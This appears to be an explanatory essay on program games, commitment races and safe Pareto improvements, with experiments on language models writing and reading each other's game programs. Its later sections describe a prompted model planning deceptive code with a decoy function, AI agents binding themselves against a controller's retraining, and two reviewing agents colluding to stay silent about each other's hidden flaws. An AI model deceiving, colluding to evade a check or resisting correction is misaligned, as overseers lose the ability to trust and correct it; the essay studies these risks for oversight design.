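A smart contract can support both assumptions. It is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep together. The computers all run the contract and accept only the result its code produces, so its author cannot quietly replace it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) mentions such contracts as a way to make a payment depend on the terms of other people's contracts. Countries could do something similar with climate bills that take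 effect only if other countries pass matching ones.

But the people who run a blockchain can override a smart contract if enough of them agree. In 2016, an attacker exploited a mistake in the code of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained about a third of its money. The contract had run as written, but most of Ethereum's participants agreed to alter the record so that the investors got their money back.

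The simplest solution is for a third party to run both programs, as Cecile does, but the players then have to trust it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022, told its customers that its software automatically closed accounts whose losses became too large. But its code exempted Alameda Research, a trading firm owned mostly by FTX's founder.

Players who cannot bind themselves fully in one step may be able to do so gradually, which Conitzer and Oesterheld compare to nuclear disarmament. The players take turns giving up some of their options, for instance by adding a line of code that rules them out, and each checks the other's last step before taking the next. A player gives up an option because this induces the other to continue. The steps must be arranged so that nobody gains by stopping halfway. This is not always possible, but players who can rule out randomising can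 always reach cooperation this way.

### When the code is a neural network

The behaviour of a neural network depends mainly on its weights, the numbers adjusted in training. A processor can fingerprint weights as easily as text, so the other player can be sure which network it faces, but it still may not know what that network will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, doubt that independently trained agents will understand commitments encoded in each other's weights unless their developers deliberately coordinate.

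Permanence is also harder to provide, because if an agent keeps learning, its weights change and no longer match the earlier fingerprint. The agent can stop learning, or its developer can put the commitment in a separate part that does not learn. DiGiovanni and Clifton think programs like ε-grounded FairBot could work this way, with fixed code for checking the opponent and a network that has learned which actions to take. The fixed part binds the agent only if every relevant action must pass through it. If the network can also send messages or move money by another route, the opponent has to check that route too.

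### Commitments that serve threats

A player can use binding code to demand an unfair share. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, suppose a demanding program cooperates half the time with an opponent that always cooperates with it, and defects against any other opponent. If the opponent accepts, the demanding program gets 2.5 and the opponent gets 0.5, as in the folk theorem arrangement. Programs can recognise each other's type from their code, so a flexible program accepts these terms from a demanding one but cooperates fully with another flexible one.

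| | Other demands | Other is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| First demands | 0, 0 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| First is flexible | 0.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

The choice between these programs is a game of *Chicken*, named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In two of its equilibria, one player demands and the other gives in. In the third, both choose at random. If the other player demands with probability q, demanding is worth 2.5(1 − q) and being flexible is worth 2(1 − q) + 0.5q. These are equal at q = ½, so both players demand in a quarter of encounters. They get 1.25 each on average, compared with 2 each if both were flexible.

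The demand would be much weaker if the player making it could withdraw it. Suppose the opponent's program accepts only the equal split. A demanding player who could still switch programs would settle for 2 instead of 0, and an opponent who expected this would hold out. Game theorists call such a threat non-credible, because nobody has a reason to carry it out once it has failed. Binding code makes the threat credible by removing the option to back down. People sometimes make such threats credible without code. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda cites experiments in which one person proposes a split of some money and a second accepts or rejects it. The second person typically rejects an unfair split, even though both then get nothing.

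### The race to commit first

If one player can publish a binding demand before the other has chosen a program, the other gets 0.5 by giving in and 0 by making its own demand, so it gives in and the first player gets 2.5. Each player therefore wants to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that this will push AI systems to bind themselves before they have thought enough.

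Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that judge an action only by its expected consequences, and so disregard whether somebody created the situation to exploit them. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the victim to yield, and yields to a credible threat unless yielding would invite too many more. He counts an agent as second, rather than first, if it already knows of the other's commitment when it makes its own, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time. Learning about the other player can be a disadvantage, because an agent that knows of a binding demand has a reason to submit to it.

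If both sides hurry, they may bind themselves to incompatible demands. Anthony DiGiovanni's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives an example in which two AI systems want the same resource. Each can make its successor demand 60% of it, but needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in the demand before they find out.

This can happen even when neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that bind themselves to punish bullies severely but use different definitions of a fair demand. For example, suppose they have to divide 10 hours of computing time, and the second can use at most 5. John Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of the two shares, which gives each system 5 hours. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's solution makes the shares proportional to the most each system could get, here 10 and 5 hours, so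 the first gets about 6.7 and the second about 3.3. If the first system uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution and the second uses Nash's, the first asks for about 6.7 hours, which is fair by its own definition, and the second punishes it for bullying.

Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent system may fail to foresee this problem and commit to something more sensible. The system also sees the advantage of committing early and has to weigh this against the benefit of further thought, so it may commit before it is wise enough to foresee the problem. Even if people seldom carry out devastating threats, he argues, an AI system might, because it can bind itself just by changing its code, may be harder to retaliate against, and may care less about its reputation. He also points out that people do fight costly wars when there is no authority above them. These arguments show that the danger is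 possible but not how likely it is. Kokotajlo described his claims as weakly held and was not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

A program can discourage demands by refusing some of them. If it gives in to a demanding program with probability 0.79 and otherwise defects, the demanding player expects 0.79 × 2.5, or about 1.98, slightly less than the 2 it could get from an equal split. This deters a player who reads the program before choosing. A player who has already committed to the demand cannot respond, and both get 0 in 21% of encounters. The demanding player can also commit first, so that the program loses by refusing.

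*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, proposed that an agent should avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment, so that the other side can't influence it. The post claimed that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could do this easily. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposal might still stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into a disaster.

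An agent can also attach an acceptable compromise to its threat. In the Effective Altruism Foundation's version, the agent commits to carry out the threat only if the other refuses a particular split. Both agents gain if each gets more from the split than it would expect from the original contest. In the game above, the equal split qualifies because each agent gets 2, which is more than the 1.25 it would expect from the contest. A split of 2.2 and 1.4 also qualifies, so the agents can still clash over which compromise to propose.

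### Making a clash less costly

Caspar Oesterheld took a different approach in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2016. According to the center's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Tobias Baumann published the first post about it in 2017 and called it *surrogate goals*. An agent that expects threats adopts an additional goal that it does not really value, and makes this goal slightly easier to threaten than its true ones. A rational threatener then targets the surrogate goal. If the agent refuses to give in and the threatener carries out the threat, the agent loses nothing it really values.

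A surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes that the agent will respond to threats against it as it would to threats against its true goals. The agent might also protect the surrogate goal with another surrogate, and so on. Each new goal has to be a little easier to threaten than the last, so the agent could end up giving away much more than it intended.

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed a more general version. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in the instructions players give their delegates that leaves no player worse off than the original instructions would have, whatever the delegates would have done. The players don't need to know how likely the delegates were to clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties that would go to war over a territory.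 They can instead tell their delegates to hold a lottery that gives each party the same chance of getting the territory as the war would have, without any fighting.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players could both add this clause to their programs: "If the other program also contains this clause and our demands clash, cooperate." Two programs whose demands clash then get 2 each instead of 0, and nothing else changes. Whatever programs the players would otherwise have submitted, adding the clause leaves both at least as well off.

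This holds only as long as the rest of each program stays the same. Once the clause is common, players no longer have to fear a clash. Demanding earns a player 2.5 against a flexible opponent and 2 against a demanding one, while being flexible earns 2 and 0.5. Everyone therefore demands, which is harmless here because each player gets 2. But suppose the clause makes both programs cooperate only half the time after a clash, which gives each player 1. Demanding is still better against either type, so both players demand and get 1 each. Without the clause, they would have averaged 1.25 each in the equilibrium where both choose at random. A change that is safe for any given pair of programs can therefore make the players worse off by changing which programs they choose.

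### When players have a reason to adopt the clause

A player might refuse such a clause because the risk of a clash makes its opponent more willing to give in. DiGiovanni and colleagues examined when this worry is unfounded. They assumed only that each player submits the best program given its possibly mistaken beliefs about the opponent. They did not assume an ordinary equilibrium, because players in equilibrium know what to expect from each other.

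In their main example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting.

| What the assistants choose | First owner's payoff | Second owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each owner believes that the other's program will probably accept the slot chosen by a program that never changes its choice. Each owner then submits a program that always chooses that owner's favourite slot, and both get 0.

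DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step to such programs:

1. The program checks whether its opponent can renegotiate too.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both used their original programs, which serve as defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, it plays its part in the improvement. In all other cases, it follows its default.

Here, both programs might replace a clash with slot 3, so that each owner gets 1.

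DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that an owner never expects to lose by adding this step if the owner is certain that nobody will punish it. This means that when no renegotiation takes place, the opponent's program must act as it would have acted towards the default. If the opponent cannot renegotiate or names a different improvement, the outcome is the same as without the step. If both name the same improvement, the owner does at least as well as before. Because the step does not always make the owner better off, they also assume that owners who are indifferent will include it. The proof takes the owner's beliefs about the opponent as given and does not cover how those beliefs would change if everyone knew that such clauses were common.

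The two programs still have to name the same improvement, and their owners may disagree about which one, as they did about the slots. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list all the outcomes it would accept. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks a shared outcome that no other shared outcome improves on for both players. An outcome is efficient if no Pareto improvement on it exists. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, they proved that owners have no reason to avoid programs that together guarantee each owner at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the example, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and any lottery between them, so the guaranteed minimum is 1 for each owner.

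To reach the floor, the first owner's program adds every outcome that gives the second owner exactly 1 and the first at least 1. The second owner's program does the same with the roles reversed, so both lists now contain the outcome in which each gets 1. The first owner risks little, because the added outcomes give the second owner no more than the floor. If the first program had also offered an outcome worth 2 to each owner, the second owner would have had a reason to remove slot 1 from its own list and hold out for the better offer. DiGiovanni and colleagues also showed that the guarantee cannot be higher in general, since under some beliefs the players never get more than the floor.

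The lists must be able to depend on the opponent's program. Otherwise, adding the floor could backfire against an opponent who would have agreed to something better, because the rule might pick the floor instead. The proof also requires each owner to be certain that the opponent will either ignore the additions or accept some of them. Each program must be able to read the other exactly and recognise that the other follows the same template.

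In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this guarantee is worthless. A player who cooperates alone gets −1, and that outcome is efficient, so the floor is −1, below the 0 that each player gets in a clash. The clause that replaces a clash with mutual cooperation works only if both players choose that improvement. They may well do so, since it treats them equally, but the theorem does not ensure it.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can verify only afterwards. In some cases, the paper gives efficient methods for deciding whether such an improvement exists, and in others it shows that the problem is computationally hard. DiGiovanni warns in the 2026 agenda that even where an improvement exists, AI systems or their supervisors might lock in commitments that rule it out. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and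 reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes plans to test AI models for such tendencies.

### Secrets that stand in the way of an agreement

DiGiovanni and Clifton drop the assumption, made so far, that the players know each other's payoffs. In their example, two countries are close to war over a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers a split, and country 2 accepts it or fights. Suppose that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 and that country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong country 2 expects 0.6 from war, and a weak one 0.2.

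Country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that country 2 is strong. If it offers 0.6, country 2 always accepts, and country 1 keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights. Country 1 gets 0.8 if country 2 accepts and 0.2 if it fights, an average of 0.65. It therefore makes the lower offer, despite the 25% risk of war.

A strong country 2 could try to avoid the war by inviting inspectors. Country 1 might then offer 0.7 and keep 0.3, which gives each side 0.1 more than fighting would. In many situations, being able to prove such facts is enough to get them revealed, because those with good news share it and others infer bad news from silence. But here the inspectors would also discover a weak point in country 2's defences. Suppose country 1 could gain 0.1 by attacking this point, and country 2 would lose 0.2. Country 2 would then end up with at most 0.5, so it prefers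 to fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with conditional disclosure. Country 2's device admits the inspectors if country 1's device is bound to offer 0.7 to a strong opponent and to leave the weak point alone. A weak country 2 cannot claim the same share, because the inspection would reveal its weakness. They also proved a folk theorem for such devices. Any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each player's expected payoff is at least what that player could secure while the others punish it and keep their secrets from it. The punishing players may have to share information with one another to coordinate, but they must not share it with the player they are punishing.

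They also wrote a program that does this by simulation, like ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates with programs that disclose and cooperate in return, even if their code is different. However, a player may be able to gain a little by deviating. At ε = 0.01, this gain is at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

Sharing code may let the opponent read the secret in it. A developer could keep the secret in a separate module and share only the module that makes decisions. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the devices allow. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 were transparent enough for any of this, and they present it as an ideal to work towards.

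### When the agent can bind itself too

A controller that commits first can get the Stackelberg value because the agent must take the commitment as given. If the agent can also bind itself visibly, it can bargain. In the earlier contract example, effort costs the agent 3 and raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8, and success is worth 10 to the controller. A bonus of 5 gives the controller 4 and the agent 1 on average.

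Now suppose the agent first commits to making an effort only for a bonus of at least 7.5. The controller gets 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 if it pays 7.5, and also gets 2 if it pays no bonus and the agent makes no effort. The controller is therefore just willing to pay, and the agent keeps the whole gain from its effort.

| Who makes a binding commitment | Controller | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller offers 5 | 4 | 1 |
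| Agent demands 7.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the controller and the agent both bind themselves, the agent makes no effort, and the controller still pays the bonus of 5 when the agent succeeds by luck. Only the controller is worse off, because a bonus of 5 gives the agent the same payoff whether or not it works. With a bonus of 5.5, refusing to work would reduce the agent's payoff from 1.4 to 1.1. A controller facing such an agent therefore has a reason to pay slightly more than the minimum.

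The controller and the agent could also agree to replace a clash with a bonus of 6.25, which would give the controller 3 and the agent 2. But this would reward the agent for a demand it might not otherwise have made. A controller that can prevent the agent from binding itself does better without this agreement.

A controller can prevent an agent's demand from becoming binding by keeping the power to retrain or rewrite the agent at any time. The controller's own offer can still be binding if it is in a contract that the controller cannot alter. The controller may also have to restrict the agent's access to outside commitment devices, because an agent with its own money could place a deposit in a smart contract and arrange to forfeit the deposit if it ever worked for less than 7.5.

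The controller can lose its first move by reading the agent's code, just as it can by simulating the agent. If it finds the demand for 7.5 before setting the bonus, its best response is to pay. To avoid this, it has to commit to a rule before it reads the code, such as rejecting every agent that demands more than 5.5. The agent's designer then gains nothing by demanding more, provided the designer learns of this rule before finalizing the agent's code.

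Competition between agents also protects the controller. If it can replace the agent with an equally good one that works for a bonus of 5, refusing to pay 7.5 leaves it with 4 instead of 2, and it will not pay any agent more than 5. This protection disappears if the agents coordinate their demands.

A controller with full power to commit can even threaten actions that would hurt itself. *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games* (2024) gives an example in which a principal has information that an agent needs in two successive rounds. Both want the agent to be well informed in the second round, but the principal commits to withhold the information then unless the agent serves the principal's interest in the first. The example implies that without this commitment, the agent could ignore the threat, because the principal would have no reason to carry it out.

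A leader with partial power to commit can do worse than one with none. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, study a leader who can commit to staying within one of several sets of actions, but not to a single action. If these sets are intervals that don't overlap, her payoff lies between the Stackelberg value and what she would get by moving at the same time as the follower. With other collections of sets, she may get less than the lowest payoff she could get by moving at the same time.

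## How do language models behave when they write and read each other's programs?

People who knew the theory wrote CliqueBot, FairBot and the other programs discussed so far. Language models can now write such programs too, and they can read an opponent's program and judge what it will do without running it or proving anything about it. Experiments with these models bear on three separate claims: that models can write programs that respond to an opponent's code, that the programs they settle on are equilibria, and that models would cooperate in the same way if they played directly instead of submitting a short program.

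Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models predict what a program will do, then had models submit programs to play against each other.

### How well models predict a program's behaviour

The prediction test, SPARC, uses 239 Python programs from a public library that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and average 76 lines each. A model reads one program and predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each program to get the correct answer. A name such as "TitForTat" could reveal the answer, so they repeated the test after removing comments and class names, and again after replacing almost every name with a random string. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the twelve models.

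| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

The first two models reason before they answer by default, and the prompt told the others to do so. When the prompt asked for an immediate answer instead, accuracy fell. Mistral Small, for example, dropped from 80% to 40% on the original code, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Models also made more mistakes on programs that use randomness.

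These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of strategic reasoning, suggests that programs by newer models can be easy to follow. Independent readers given only plain-language descriptions of 100 programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly predicted the programs' moves in all 755 situations sampled. However, those programs are written in a restricted language and respond only to the state of the game.

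SPARC is also an easier task than a program game, because the opponent in SPARC always cooperates. In a program game, a reader has to predict what the opponent will do after the opponent has read the reader's code. FairBot solves this circular problem with Löb's theorem.

### How accurate a reader has to be

Suppose a reader cooperates exactly when it judges that its opponent will cooperate, and it is wrong 12% of the time, as o4-mini was in SPARC. For simplicity, suppose also that it misjudges cooperators and defectors equally often. Under the standard payoffs, an opponent that cooperates gets 3 × 0.88 − 1 = 1.64 on average, and one that defects gets 3 × 0.12 = 0.36. Cooperating is the opponent's better choice as long as the reader is wrong less than a third of the time. The experiments don't measure how often a misreading breaks cooperation.

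This assumes that the opponent can't influence the errors. A player trying to exploit the reader can look for a defecting program that seems cooperative. If the reader misjudges that program more than about 55% of the time, the player does better by submitting it than by cooperating. High average accuracy doesn't protect the reader, because the player needs only one such program. Scrambling the names is a mild test of this danger, because the changes were random, not designed to mislead. It still lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points for o4-mini and 13 for GPT-4.1 Nano.

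A language model can predict its opponent's move correctly and still respond badly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this gap between understanding an opponent and acting on that understanding. One remedy is to have the model predict the opponent's move before it chooses its own.

### What models submit against one opponent

In the main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used one model, Kimi K2, for both players. A match has ten stages. In each stage, each player describes a strategy in words and turns it into a Python program. The two programs then play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players score 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0.

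Before writing a program, the model reads the program its opponent wrote in the previous stage. When the new program runs, it also receives the opponent's current program as input, as in the theory.

The researchers gave the players three different objectives:

- The payoff maximiser should get the highest score it can and defend itself against attempts to reduce it.
- The cooperative player should also maximise its score, but in the most cooperative way available and without deceiving or harming the opponent.
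- The deceptive player should maximise its score and may mislead the opponent, including through the logic or presentation of its code.

They also used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. Each coin earns 1 point for the player who takes it, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs the other player 2 points, so players cooperate by leaving those coins alone. The researchers ran ten matches for each pairing.

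All three types generally did best against the cooperative player. The other two types exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive players did not score much higher than their opponents. GPT-4o classified only about 10% of the programs written after the first stage as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

After the first stage, the programs made little use of the opponent's current code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and mostly turned into variants of tit for tat, which responds to the opponent's moves. The model had read the opponent's previous program before writing its own, so the model's informal reading largely replaced inspection by the program.

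This differs from what the theory recommends. CliqueBot, FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot all respond to the opponent's current program, so a defector loses in the same encounter. A program based on the opponent's previous code can be out of date as soon as the opponent submits a new program. Tit for tat compensates by responding to the opponent's moves, but it needs several rounds. The experiment doesn't show what the models would submit in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, where there would be no earlier moves to respond to.

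### A cooperative and a deceptive program

In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, for programs that cooperate with similar programs. This is a looser version of CliqueBot's equality test. The prompt suggested some rules, which together describe a program like this:

1. Search the opponent's text for signs of cooperation, such as a check for its own source code, and count how often it mentions cooperating and defecting.
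2. If the text is very short, assume that the opponent is simple and perhaps cooperate. If it is long and complicated, be cautious.
3. If this settles nothing, use a fallback such as tit for tat.

Two players wrote their programs independently, and the programs then played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

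Programs with different texts can therefore cooperate without their authors agreeing on anything in advance. But the result doesn't show that reading the code was responsible, because two tit-for-tat programs would also continue to cooperate after a cooperative round. A defector could also easily trick the rules by filling its text with unused mentions of cooperation, while CliqueBot would defect against it immediately. Programs that use these rules accept more partners than CliqueBot does, but they lose its protection against exploitation.

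In the deceptive example, from the ninth stage of a Coin Game match, the model noticed that its opponent followed a fixed rule for choosing which coin to approach. It planned a program that would try each possible move, predict the opponent's reply, and pick the move with the best result. To hide this, it planned to add a decoy function that looked like a simple rule but did nothing, and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved version of that simple rule.

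The finished program looks one move ahead, but it contains neither the decoy nor the comment. The prompt for the coding step told the model not to include comments, which may explain why the comment is missing. The program also never uses the opponent's current code. It contains its own version of the rule that the model read in the previous stage, so its predictions fail if the opponent changes the rule. Judging by its variable names, it also mixes up the two coins when it predicts where the opponent will go.

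This case also makes the figures on deception harder to interpret. GPT-4o labelled some programs as feints, nearly all of them written by deceptive players. But it saw the written plans as well as the code, while the opponent saw only the code, so it may have counted deceptions that were in the plan but not in the program. And since the prompt had invited these players to mislead, the experiment provides little evidence about whether models would do so unprompted.

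### Do the programs reach an equilibrium?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also examined which of the three types would survive in an evolving population. They measured the average payoff of each type against each other type, then calculated how the types' shares of the population would change if those with above-average payoffs grew and the others shrank. In the Coin Game, the payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, so which type wins depends on the initial shares.

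The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. This claim is limited because the calculation compares only three groups of programs, not every program a player could submit. For example, two tit-for-tat programs get 30 points each over the ten rounds, but a program that plays tit-for-tat until the last round and then defects gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 against tit-for-tat. The players know the number of rounds, so they could find this improvement. Two tit-for-tat programs are therefore close to an equilibrium but not in one. Programs that also checked each other's code could prevent the final defection, but most of the models' programs no longer included such checks by then.

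Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, looked for equilibria more systematically. They began with a problem in training neural networks to respond to each other. One network can't easily take another's weights as input, because there may be millions of them and because two networks can behave alike with very different weights. Source code is shorter and easier to interpret, so Lin and colleagues used a language model, o4-mini, as an approximate interpreter of it. Their method has four steps:

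1. The model reads the opponent's program and writes a response.
2. The computer tests the response for errors and plays it against the opponent's program.
3. A second procedure turns the errors and results into written feedback, which it uses to revise the model's prompt. The model then tries again.
4. After several attempts, the players swap roles. At the end, the method returns the pair of programs with the highest combined payoff.

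Lin and colleagues tested their method on three small games in which both players always get the same payoff. In one, each player gets 11 if both choose the first action and 7 if both choose the second, but loses 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The programs reached the best outcome almost immediately in all three games. They did less well in a task where two players must collect food together on a 5 × 5 grid. Some attempts came close to the best known result, but the average was unstable and fell towards the end. Lin and colleagues did not compare their method with any other.

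We can learn little about program equilibrium from these results. In the game with the loss of 30, each final program always chooses the first action and ignores the opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues point out that constant programs that play an equilibrium of the base game are automatically a program equilibrium. Since the players' interests coincide, neither has a reason to deceive or exploit the other, and both would accept the pair with the highest combined payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that wrote the best response to a constant program would always defect.

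One of these constant programs includes a request, written as a comment, for the other player to match its choice. The comment has no effect when the program runs, but the model that writes the next program will read it. Unlike a proof checker, a language model that interprets code can therefore be persuaded.

### Reading a fixed opponent

Two experiments from 2026 test one-sided reading with newer models. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) studied what models gain from an opponent's code in competitive games such as BattleSnake. In 540 tournaments, a model wrote programs to beat a fixed opponent. It was given the rules of the game alone, the rules and a reconstruction of the opponent's program, or the rules and the opponent's actual code. All five models won more often with the reconstruction than with the rules alone, and more often still with the actual code. Weaker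 models gained the most, because stronger ones found good strategies over several attempts without this help.

Models had made the reconstructions by watching the opponent play and by writing test programs to provoke revealing moves. On average, the moves of GPT-5's reconstructions were 72% closer to the opponent's than those of a simple starting program. For GPT-oss-120b, the weakest of twelve models, the figure was 34%. Keeping code secret may therefore give a program only partial protection. But the opponents never adapted or tried to hide their strategy, and doing so would make reconstruction harder.

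*GENSTRAT* also compares play with and without access to the opponent's program across 520 pairs of games. In both studies, the opponent's program is fixed and cannot respond to the reader's code. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to write programs that respond to other programs. This is good evidence that models can use code to compete, but cooperation depends on each program responding to the other.

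### When the model itself is the player

In the experiments on program games, the model writes a short program that plays the game, and the other player can read everything that determines the program's move. If the model chose the move itself, the relevant "code" would be its weights and prompt, which no other player could read in the same way.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, came closer to this situation. They told nine models how similar they were to the other player, as a percentage, before a single Prisoner's Dilemma. A player that takes this figure seriously might reason as follows. Suppose that both players currently intend to defect, and that if one switches to cooperation, the other does the same with probability b. With the standard payoffs, switching is worth

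2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1,

so it pays if b is above one third. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because neither player's choice causes the other's.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, eight of the models almost always defected. The exception was the oldest, GPT-4o, which chose at random. Six of the models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.6, always defected at a similarity of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They began to cooperate fully between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, usually because it treated the other player's choice as independent of its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 7 out of 10 trials, but never at 100%.

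However, the models were poor at judging whether the figure meant anything. It made little difference when Kundu and colleagues told them that it came from a particular test, such as one on moral dilemmas, personality or scientific knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high values even when told that the figure came from dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised that such a figure was meaningless, but when it was 100%, one still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%.

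The researchers also had models read another model's answers and reasoning and estimate the similarity themselves. The models gave high estimates even on a difficult knowledge test where their answers often differed. Their estimates fell when they saw only the answers. Similar-sounding explanations seem to have convinced them more than similar decisions. A player that intends to defect could exploit this by imitating the other's style of reasoning.

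These results come from particular models, several of them small, and may not hold for later models. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which more capable models were more favourable to reasoning from similarity. Future models may also check more carefully where a similarity figure comes from.

The evidence therefore best supports the claim that models can write programs that respond to an opponent's code. It only weakly supports the claim that they reach equilibria, and it does not yet show that a model would cooperate because it had read the other model's actual policy. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to get language models to cooperate, names simulation as a natural extension. Simulation does not require interpreting a model's weights, but it could not fully predict a model that chooses at random, as GPT-4o did here.

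## Should a controller let its agents read one another?

Most work on program games aims to get programs to cooperate. A controller may want the opposite if it uses one agent to check another. For example, a developer may have one AI system look for flaws in another's code, or have two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. These methods fail if the agents protect each other. Duclaux and colleagues call this *collusion*, meaning that the agents coordinate on an outcome that they prefer but that defeats the purpose of the check.

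### When silence is cooperation

Suppose a controller has two coding agents review each other's work, and each agent has hidden a flaw in its own. Each flaw is worth 2 to its author if nobody reports it. If the other agent reports it, the controller removes it, fines the author 1 and pays the reporter 1. In each pair of payoffs, the first agent's is listed first.

| | Other stays silent | Other reports |
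|---|---|---|
| First stays silent | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First reports | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These are the standard payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where staying silent is cooperation and reporting is defection. Agents that cannot rely on each other both report, and the controller finds both flaws. If the agents can read each other's code, two copies of CliqueBot, or two copies of DupocBot, stay silent and get 2 each.

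The controller could raise the bonus until even a pair that coordinates prefers to report. With a bonus of b, two agents that report each other get b − 1 each, which is more than 2 if b is above 3. But agents that do honest work and find nothing to report get 0, so once b is above 1, they would gain by planting flaws for each other to find.

A larger fine doesn't solve this problem. If the bonus for reporting is b and the fine is F, two agents that plant flaws and report each other get b − F each. Any bonus that makes this scheme better for them than silence also makes it better than honest work. The controller therefore has to keep the bonus small and rely on each agent being tempted to report the other, which works only if the agents can't commit to staying silent.

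### Inspectors who side with the people they inspect

Companies have the same problem with supervisors. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty, and a supervisor who inspects a sample and reports the number of faults to the principal. If the principal can monitor all payments between the worker and the supervisor, it can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie. It can then pay the worker less for each reported fault.

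Tirole then allows hidden payments. Suppose each reported fault costs the worker 10. The worker can offer the supervisor 5 for each fault left out of the report, and both gain 5. The principal could outbid the worker by paying the supervisor more than 10 per reported fault, but the worker and supervisor could then make faulty parts on purpose and share the profit. Tirole concluded that in this example the principal can't get any information at any price, so it might as well not hire a supervisor.

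Paying for reports works better if the supervisor reports something that the supervisor and worker can't produce at will. For example, a worker may claim that an easy job was difficult. If the supervisor can prove that it was easy but can't fake the proof, the principal can offer more for the proof than the worker would pay to suppress it. The pair can't profit by making more jobs easy. Tirole also mentions that the principal can tie the supervisor's pay to a result that the principal observes directly, which gives the supervisor a reason to be strict.

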